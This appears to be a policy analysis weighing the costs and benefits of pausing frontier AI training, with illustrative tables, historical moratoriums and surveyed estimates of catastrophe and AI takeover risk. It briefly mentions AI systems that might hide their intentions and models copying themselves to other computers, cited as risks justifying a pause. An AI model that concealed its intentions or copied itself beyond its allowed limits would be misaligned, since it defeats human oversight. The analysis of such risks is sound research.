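The table combines these costs for one company, using the \$40 million financing cost and invented numbers for the rest. The training cluster costs \$400 million a month, half of it is idle in the first month, and the idle share halves every month after that. The next model would have added \$300 million of profit in the first month, growing by 10 percent a month, and the company never recovers the profit it misses.

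| Month of the halt | Idle chips | Financing | Postponed profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$200m | \$40m | \$300m | \$540m |
| 2 | \$100m | \$40m | \$330m | \$470m |
| 3 | \$50m | \$40m | \$363m | \$453m |
| 4 | \$25m | \$40m | \$399m | \$464m |
| 5 | \$13m | \$40m | \$439m | \$492m |
| 6 | \$6m | \$40m | \$483m | \$529m |

The monthly cost falls until the third month, as the company finds other uses for its chips, then rises as it misses more profit. In the table, the chips' other work is valued at exactly what the chips cost. If they earned more than that by serving customers, the halt would cost less. Moving staff makes little difference by comparison, because even at \$1 million a year each, 100 employees cost about \$8 million a month.

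Investors did not seem to expect Anthropic's delay to be very damaging. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to \$98.85, after the announcement. This is weak evidence about the delay's cost, because the essay announcing it also proposed new laws and other measures that investors may have been reacting to.

By the table's numbers, a six-week halt costs about \$0.7 billion. If it delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, each day gained would cost roughly \$300 million. That would be a poor bargain if delay were the only aim, but Anthropic's main purpose was to improve security and alignment before training a stronger model. Making the company's own researchers wait to use the new model might gain the same time for less money, since the company could sell the model in the meantime.

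## Whether a pause preserves or uses up the option to pause again

A government that pauses AI training this year may want to pause again when models are more dangerous. The option to pause later has its own value, and the first pause can raise that value if people learn that pausing is possible, or lower it if they decide never to try again.

### Is the will to pause a limited stock?

In 2024 the researcher Carl Shulman said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a pause would achieve much more once AI was accelerating its own development. At that stage, he said, having six months for safety work instead of two could make an enormous difference, and clear evidence of danger would bring more political support. He worried that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, would give up the chance of a later one.

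Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, has usually thought in terms of having "limited chips to spend on pausing", so that pausing now leaves less room to pause later. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, he tentatively preferred an international pause in two years to one now, because more capable AI could help with the research by then, which might make the pause ten times as beneficial.

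Wei Dai asked why there should be only one pause, since an early pause could set a precedent and build the institutions for another. It could also make the next pause more useful if developers spent the first one making AI better at philosophy and long-term strategy. Dai expects AI to lag in these fields because training data is scarce and feedback is slow, so without an early pause, AI might be little help with them during a later one. Davidson replied that AI has seemed fairly good at these skills so far.

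Davidson conceded that a pause today might make another more likely, but thought it could also make one less likely if nothing useful came of it, as would probably have happened with a pause just after GPT-4. Dai conceded that if people have the will for only one short pause, it is unclear when to use it.

The comparison with chips fits a company's lead better than it fits political will. A company uses up some of its lead if it pauses alone, but not if an international pause binds every rival. Political will, however, can grow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the technology. Competition, profit and President Trump's opposition were still obstacles to a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training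 that summer and delayed more later in the year, so a short, partial pause doesn't seem to exhaust a company's willingness to pause again.

Katja Grace argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) that pausing once would make another pause much more likely, because a major obstacle is the belief that pausing can't be done. Grace also doubts that anyone could stop at exactly the right moment, because a halt takes time to organise. Some commenters thought the U.S. government could act quickly, since it had just restricted the release of some new models. Another expected a full international pause to take years of negotiation.

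One commenter offered Covid as a counterexample. Governments gained experience with lockdowns, but many people came to resent them, and opponents have since had years to organise. Whether practice helps may depend on whether people think the first attempt worked.

### A choice with two dates

Suppose a government can pause now, later, both or neither. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a pause now brings a net benefit of 1 and a later one brings 10, in line with Davidson's guess. If the government doesn't pause now, it has a 40 percent chance of managing to pause later, so waiting is worth 4. The table shows what an early pause is worth, depending on how it affects that chance.

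| Chance of a later pause after an early one | Value of pausing now | Gain over waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | −3 |
| 20% | 3 | −1 |
| 30% | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 5 | 1 |
| 60% | 7 | 3 |

Write $a$ for the benefit of the early pause and $b$ for that of the later one. If the chance of a later pause is $p$ without an early pause and $q$ after one, pausing now is better whenever

$$p - q < \frac{a}{b}$$

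In the example, an early pause is worth having unless it lowers the chance of a later one by more than 10 percentage points. If that chance was already below 10 percent, the early pause is worth having even if it rules out the later one. But if the early pause achieves nothing in itself, it is worth having only if it makes the later one more likely.

A commenter on Grace's post felt "basically 50-50" about whether an early pause would help or hurt the chance of a later one. If the chance is equally likely to rise from 40 to 60 percent or fall to 20, the early pause is worth 5 on average, still more than waiting. This uncertainty is therefore a weak argument against an early pause that is useful in itself.

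Dai's point about better AIs concerns the size of the later benefit. If the early pause raised that benefit from 10 to 15, the break-even chance of a later pause would fall from 30 to 20 percent.

A government may also be able to make a later pause more likely without pausing now. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. If those tools raised the chance of a later pause from 40 to 60 percent, they would be worth 2 before counting their cost. An early pause that left the chance unchanged would add less. The government could do both, and a short early pause would show whether the tools worked.

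### Why a pause may not end on schedule

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments could pass an open-ended ban, keep extending a temporary one, or regulate so strictly that the effect was the same. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors to shut for three months, and they never reopened.

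Barnett expects governments to extend a pause by default because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. Barnett cites estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result about every nine months, though the nine-month figure is very uncertain and comes from image recognition. If both trends continued through a two-year pause, the same budget would go more than ten times as far at the end. Each extension would add to this overhang, making resuming look more dangerous and governments more reluctant to end the pause.

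Bostrom argues that a delay could also continue indefinitely because the people in charge may always be healthy and not very old, so waiting a few decades suits them. When the new date arrives, they have been replaced by others in the same position, who also prefer to wait. Bostrom also thinks a government moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

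According to Barnett, a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a world government with intrusive surveillance, because training dangerous AI would eventually become cheap. That makes an indefinite pause worse but also less likely, since most countries would probably rather end the pause than live under such a government. A pause of ten or twenty years seems a more realistic danger, because it would be long enough to do a lot of harm, but governments might still be able to enforce it by monitoring chip factories and large data centres.

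### Fourteen ways for a pause to go wrong

A pause that lasts too long is only one of 14 problems on a list by Bostrom. They fall into four groups:

- **People turn against pausing.** They may conclude that an early pause was pointless, or stop believing those who gave warnings if no catastrophe follows. Some campaigners may become violent, and AI companies may unite to play down the risks.
- **Development moves somewhere worse.** It may continue in less careful countries, in secret, or in the military if the rules exempt national security. Governments may accuse each other of cheating, or race harder once they see how important AI is.
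- **The pause does harm while it lasts.** Paperwork may crowd out real safety work, a recession may increase conflict, and the world remains exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- **The ending goes wrong.** An overhang may cause a sudden leap in capability, the system that enforces the pause may make society more totalitarian, or the pause may become permanent.

One critic replied that many of these are failures to pause properly, because a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. The critic added that the objection that it is too early to pause was stronger in 2023 than in 2026. But a government can't be sure how well its policy will work, so it has to allow for a pause that leaks or leaves an overhang.

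The list gives no probabilities, and its dangers can't simply be added together because some make others less likely. A pause that every country evades is unlikely to become permanent, while one strict enough to prevent evasion is more likely to leave a powerful enforcement system behind.

### What happened after earlier moratoriums

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by combining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria with new genes for toxins, drug resistance or tumour viruses might escape. The halt lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it in February 1975 with safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment. A few experiments remained off limits.

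This moratorium probably made later restraint easier. It led to review committees that continued after it ended, and U.S. authorities were able to relax the rules as evidence accumulated. In 2015 Berg joined other scientists in urging researchers to hold off on making heritable changes to human genes.

In October 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing proposals for such experiments. Barnett counts this among the moratoriums that governments lifted quickly, but three years would be a very long pause for AI.

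Other pauses in this field came before and after it. Flu researchers had stopped some of the same work in January 2012, in a pause that was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The earlier pauses didn't use up the option to pause again, but suspicion that Covid came from a laboratory probably did more than precedent to bring about the latest one.

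The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The halt, which had no treaty or inspections behind it, lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962, countries carried out a record 178 tests.

The three countries signed a treaty in 1963 that banned all but underground tests. Barnett presents this as a temporary moratorium that became an indefinite ban, but the ban came after almost two years of renewed testing and allowed the underground tests that the moratorium had stopped. The talks that began in 1958 helped produce the treaty, but the sudden Soviet return to testing made American leaders wary of another halt without inspections.

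Limits on human germline editing, which changes genes that children can inherit, come closest to an indefinite pause. Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though some allow laboratory research. In December 2015, the US Congress passed a spending law with a clause that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. The clause expires with each spending law, but Congress was still renewing it a decade later.

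These limits did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that twins had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The limits are still in place, so we can't tell from them whether a second pause would be easier, but they have not discouraged people from asking for more. In 2019 a group of scientists proposed a global moratorium of about five years, and in 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for one of ten years.

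Money may explain some of the difference between these cases. Few companies had much to gain from germline editing, so there was little pressure to lift the limits. AI companies have enormous sums at stake and governments see military advantages, so an AI pause is more likely to collapse like the nuclear one than to continue out of habit. But four famous cases are too few to estimate a probability from.

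### Dates, conditions and renewable terms

Some supporters of a pause reply to Barnett that it should last until developers meet a stated safety condition, however long that takes. This avoids resuming development while the danger remains. But Barnett doubts that anyone could meet a condition requiring proof that AI is safe, even in decades. Bostrom thinks a rule that permits AGI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible standards would be hard to specify precisely.

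The biological moratoriums suggest a more achievable condition for ending a pause. Both ended when the authorities or the scientists themselves had agreed on a way to manage the danger, rather than when researchers had proved their experiments safe. An AI pause could similarly end once outside inspectors had access to the companies' internal models and the companies had secured their weights against theft. However, companies might formally meet this condition while the danger remained.

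A condition can also determine when a pause starts. A government could require a halt once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers without help. This would save political will until there was evidence of danger, and people who oppose a pause now might accept it. But this approach works only if the tests detect the ability in time.

The table compares three ways to end a pause whose purpose is to complete some piece of safety work.

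| Time the work needs | Fixed six months | Until the work is done | Six-month terms, renewed if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Ends after 6 months | Ends after 3 months | Ends after 6 months |
| 9 months | Ends 3 months too early | Ends after 9 months | Ends after 12 months if renewed once |
| 30 months | Ends 24 months too early | Ends after 30 months | Ends after 30 months if renewed four times |
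| Impossible | Ends after 6 months | Never ends | Ends when a renewal fails |

If each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing, the pause has an 80 percent chance of lasting long enough for the nine-month job, but only a 41 percent chance of lasting long enough for the 30-month one. If the work is impossible, the pause lasts 30 months on average instead of forever.

Renewable terms keep both choices open, because the government can lift or extend the pause at the end of each term. But every renewal needs new support, which is a serious drawback if political will is limited. Renewal can also become routine, as it seems to have with the American clause on germline editing.

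A fixed end date keeps open the choice to resume work but makes the pause harder to continue. If the pause ends on time, people see that agreeing to one doesn't mean agreeing to a ban, which could make them more willing to accept the next. Extending a pause, as flu researchers did in 2012, weakens that assurance.

A government could combine the three rules by ending the pause early if developers meet the condition and otherwise letting it lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An international pause agreement could also require several months' notice before any country resumes. That would give other countries time to respond, which they did not have in 1961, provided that inspectors could detect a country that resumed without notice.

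Amodei proposes a fixed waiting period before developers use each new model for research. Governments would not have to find new support every time, so the first pause would not use up the option to pause again. But opponents could end all the later pauses with a single repeal, and the proposal already has critics in government. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

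## A pause estimated step by step

Anyone considering a particular pause has to weigh safety, postponed benefits, rivals and lost options together. One way to do this has six steps:

1. Describe the pause and the alternative, including who halts, what continues and how the pause ends.
2. List the options that people would have on each later date with the pause and without it.
3. For each option that appears on only one list, estimate what it is worth if someone uses it, how likely that is, and how quickly it loses value or disappears.
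4. Allow for overlap, because two options that protect against the same loss are worth less together than separately.
5. Calculate what each further month gains and loses, then compare whole pauses, since some months that lose may come before months that gain.
6. Change each input until the best length changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a leading developer can either carry on as before or pause, which means it stops training models more capable than its best one, moves the freed chips to safety research and keeps serving customers. All the numbers are illustrative. A point is one percentage point of catastrophe risk, or any other loss the decision-maker considers equally bad.

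Without a pause, the risk of catastrophe is 20 points. During a pause it falls at a rate of 5 percent a month, so after $T$ months it is $20e^{-0.05T}$. People also lose 0.1 points a month in benefits from better AI. Staying ahead of the rival is worth 15 points if the developer uses its lead well, and there is an 80 percent chance that it will, so the expected loss from being overtaken is 12 points. The lead is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 12 months, so a pause adds an expected loss of 1.5 points for each month from the fifth to the twelfth.

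If $L(T)$ is the chance that the rival has overtaken by month $T$, the net gain from the pause is

$$20\,(1-e^{-0.05T}) - 0.1\,T - 12\,L(T)$$

| Month | Safety gained | Ordinary loss | Expected loss from being overtaken | Net value of the month | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.49 |
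| 4 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.50 | −0.80 | 2.42 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.50 | −0.84 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.50 | −0.91 | −0.21 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.50 | −1.04 | −4.18 |

The best pause lasts four months and gains about 3.2 points. A 12-month pause loses about 4.2.

If the rival pauses for just as long, nobody overtakes, and each extra month is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than 0.1 points. The best length is then about 46 months, which lowers the risk to 2 points and gives a net gain of 13.4 points. This assumes that safety research keeps up its pace for almost four years. If progress stopped after a year, the best length would be 12 months.

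The formula overstates the benefit of a long pause by a developer acting alone. It includes safety gained after the rival has overtaken it, when the rival's models determine the danger. If only the safety gained while the developer is still ahead counts, the 12-month pause loses 6.7 points instead of 4.2, and the result for the four-month pause does not change. The calculations below use this correction.

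### An option that expires

Suppose the developer has also reserved space in a high-security data centre and will lose it if it doesn't start training there within two months. Using the space would make the next model's weights harder to steal, which is worth 4 points. Without a pause, there is a 50 percent chance that the developer would use the space. Any pause longer than two months therefore loses another 2 points.

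The four-month pause is now worth only 1.2 points. A two-month pause keeps the reservation and is worth 1.7, so the best length falls from four months to two.

Overlap can reverse this. If a quarter of the data centre's benefit comes from protections that the developer would build anyway in the third and fourth months, the pause forecloses 1.5 points instead of 2. Both pause lengths are then worth about 1.7 points. Nobody could estimate overlap precisely enough to choose between them, so the developer would do better to ask for a longer reservation.

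An option with no fixed deadline changes the result less. If the reservation had a 5 percent chance of lapsing each month, a four-month pause would lose about 0.4 points of its value, and four months would still be the best length.

A pause can also create options. A shared pause gains 10.2 points more than the developer can gain alone, so a 10 percent chance of persuading the rival to join would add about 1 point to the value of a four-month pause.

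### Which input changes the answer

Break-even analysis finds the value of an input at which the decision changes. People then only have to judge whether the true value is above or below it. The table varies one input at a time and leaves out the data centre.

| Input | Value in the example | Four months is best if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 20 points | between 2.4 and 39 points |
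| Safety progress | 5% a month | between 0.5% and 14% a month |
| Ordinary losses | 0.1 points a month | below 0.8 points a month |
| Cost of being overtaken | 12 points | above 5.7 points |

People who disagree greatly about the danger can therefore agree on the length of this pause. Even a starting risk of 50 points would lengthen it only to 5.3 months.

The lead matters much more. If it could be anything from 2 to 14 months, the average would still be eight, but the best pause would last two months. If the range were 6 to 10 months, the best pause would last six. The developer should therefore put more effort into finding out how soon its rival could catch up than into refining its estimate of catastrophe risk.

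The best length for a shared pause, by contrast, depends on the starting risk. It is about 18 months for a starting risk of 5 points, 32 months for 10, 46 months for 20 and 64 months for 50, so governments negotiating a shared pause can't avoid arguing about how dangerous AI is.

The first month of a pause is worthwhile only if the starting risk multiplied by the monthly rate of safety progress exceeds the ordinary losses. With a starting risk of 20 points, the break-even rate is 0.5 percent a month. Gan and Bostrom both use assumed rates rather than measured ones. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent, an average of about 5 percent a month. But Bostrom assumes progress of only 5 percent a year before AGI exists, or about 0.4 percent a month, and at that rate the developer shouldn't pause at all.

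### Where the numbers can come from

Some inputs can be estimated from ordinary evidence. The developer's accounts show what a month without a new model costs it, and benchmark scores give some idea of the lead. The catastrophe risk is usually estimated through expert elicitation, a structured way of asking people with relevant knowledge for probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median answers from a panel of experts surveyed in May and June. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and describes a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports an estimate by Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. The figures for AI researchers are from a 2023 survey cited in *Views on AI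 Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

| Source of the estimate | Event caused by AI | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | Death of more than 10% of people | By 2030 | 0.08% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | Same | By 2030 | 1% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | Same | By 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | Same | By 2100 | 10% |
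| AI forecasting systems | Death of about a billion people | By 2050 | Below 5% |
| Hubinger | Death of everyone | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Christiano, if AI labs take no proactive steps | AI takeover | Within three years | Near 50% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

Christiano's estimate is about 600 times the panel's lowest one for a similar period. This is partly because the questions differ. An AI takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, and Christiano's estimate assumes that the labs do nothing. But large gaps remain when people answer the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent, about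 170 times lower.

The estimate also depends on who answers. The audience at a Harvard talk on existential risk gave an average of 50.5 percent for a question similar to the one the AI researchers answered. People who attend such a talk are not a random sample, and the question was worded slightly differently.

Probability estimates are much higher when the definition of catastrophe includes less severe harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. In 18 of 24 risk areas, its 272 experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than \$100 billion. These figures don't belong in a calculation whose other inputs assume human extinction.

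Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a decision-maker can't tell from a 20 percent forecast whether a particular action would change that probability. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the forecast would change under a different policy. For a pause, an expert could estimate the risk with no pause, with a three-month pause and with a twelve-month pause. Answers of 20, 17.2 and 11 percent would imply that safety progress cuts the remaining risk by about 5 percent a month, while answers of 20, 17 and 17 percent would imply that progress stops by the third month.

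The expert panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress may not provide such an estimate. The risk by 2100 is 8 points lower if progress is slow, but a pause might not lower it by as much. Progress could be slow because powerful AI is hard to build, which would make the world safer in ways that a pause would not. In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, whereas a six-month halt might just delay rapid progress.

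Experts' time is limited, so it helps to ask them the most important questions first. From 2022 to 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested "conditional trees", a method for finding questions about nearer events whose answers would be most informative about a distant risk. For the four-month pause, a useful question would be whether the rival will match the developer's current model within six months.

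Simulation can combine the answers and show whether they fit together, but it can't replace missing evidence.

### No market price for the danger

Real-options formulas usually require an estimate of volatility. An oil company can estimate it for an undeveloped field from daily oil prices, but there is no market in catastrophe risk. The share prices of AI companies don't help much, since they mostly reflect expected profits, and investors can't profit from correctly predicting human extinction.

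Changes in published forecasts are a possible substitute, but they measure how often people change their minds. Forecasts can also jump. According to Sarma and colleagues, between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, and their date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. The threshold formula assumes small, steady changes, so it would give wrong results for such a series even if the opinions were sound.

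This objection is a good reason not to apply the threshold formula to a halt on AI training, because the formula's result depends heavily on volatility. The objection weakens the step-by-step estimate much less, because that estimate uses probabilities and losses but not volatility.

### Small assumptions can decide the answer

One doubtful assumption can determine the result of a calculation that looks precise. In the worked example, the uncorrected formula gives a four-month pause if being overtaken subtracts 12 points, and a 46-month pause if it subtracts 10. The results differ only because the formula still includes safety gains made after the rival has overtaken. Correcting this gives four months in both cases.

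The choice of average can matter just as much. For a shared pause, the best length is 18 months using the 2023 survey's median risk of 5 percent, and 42 months using its mean of 16.2 percent. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when people multiply several probabilities that are each uncertain by orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk is about 1.6 percent, which would not justify any pause in the example.

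The mean is the correct figure for someone who wants the best expected outcome and thinks each respondent equally likely to be right, even if a few high answers dominate it. But Bates's point is useful in practice, because if the danger is probably small but possibly very large, finding out which could be worth more than any pause based on the average.

The best protection is to publish the whole calculation, including its break-even points, so that people who dislike the conclusion can try to overturn it. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test influential AI forecasts as severely as others test climate and economic models. Someone who proposes a six-month pause without a calculation is still assuming something about the lead and the speed of safety research, but nobody else can check those assumptions.

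### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of extinction risk from AI have no sound basis. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of smaller impacts. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so they can only guess.

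A good track record on other questions doesn't solve this. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an answer below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the other was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk and still have an excellent track record.

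Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people see who is consistently right about AI progress and complement scenario planning. People can check forecasters this way on events that will soon either happen or not. The project that Harford describes tries to extend this check by also forecasting smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths caused by AI, whose frequency people can observe. But smaller disasters may reveal little about a loss of control over AI if that has different causes.

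Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader objected that, given the uncertainty, policies should also help if the risk is high. The essay's answer is that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That standard is reasonable for laws, but it has little bearing on a company's decision to pause its own training, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies.

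Their criticism is strongest when a rule depends on the exact number. Lifland and colleagues, who propose a legal cap on each company's monthly risk, admit that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could therefore misuse the cap. A break-even test requires a less precise estimate. In the worked example, a developer only has to believe that the risk is between 2.4 and 39 percent to choose four months, although the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent is below even that range.

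### Choosing a plan without probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or its inputs. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes two decision rules for it that don't require probabilities for the scenarios. The max-min rule selects the plan with the best worst case. The min-max regret rule compares each plan with the best plan for each scenario, and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

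The table shows the total expected loss, in points, under each rule in the worked example. The total includes the remaining catastrophe risk, so lower is better.

| Plan | Risk of 1 point, rival continues | Risk of 20 points, rival continues | Risk of 20 points, rival pauses too | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 13.4 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
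| 12 months | 13.9 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| 46 months | 17.3 | 30.1 | 6.6 | 16.3 |
| 4 months, then continue only if the rival has paused | 1.2 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 0.2 |

Both rules choose four months among the fixed lengths, but they can disagree. If a four-month pause lost 15 points in the low-risk scenario, the max-min rule would still choose it, because that loss would be smaller than the pause's worst case of 16.8. Under the regret rule, the 15 points would count against it. This is why critics consider the max-min rule too conservative.

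The conditional plan has far lower regret than a pause of any fixed length because the developer doesn't have to predict whether the rival will pause, though it does have to find out within four months. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments agree in advance on observable events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks.

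Climate researchers already use such methods. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) looks for policies that do well across many models, without deciding how likely each model is to be right, and favours faster emissions cuts. A similar analysis wouldn't necessarily favour a longer pause in AI training, because the worst outcome in the table occurs under the longest pause.

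Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit with a worst-case guarantee, which is another kind of robustness. They say the guarantee also holds when slower expansion gives people time to make the technology safer, but it doesn't protect against a regulator's bad estimate of the danger.

The results of robust rules also depend on which scenarios people include. If the rival were secretly ahead from the start, even the four-month pause might be a mistake, but people couldn't learn this from either rule unless someone had added that scenario to the table.
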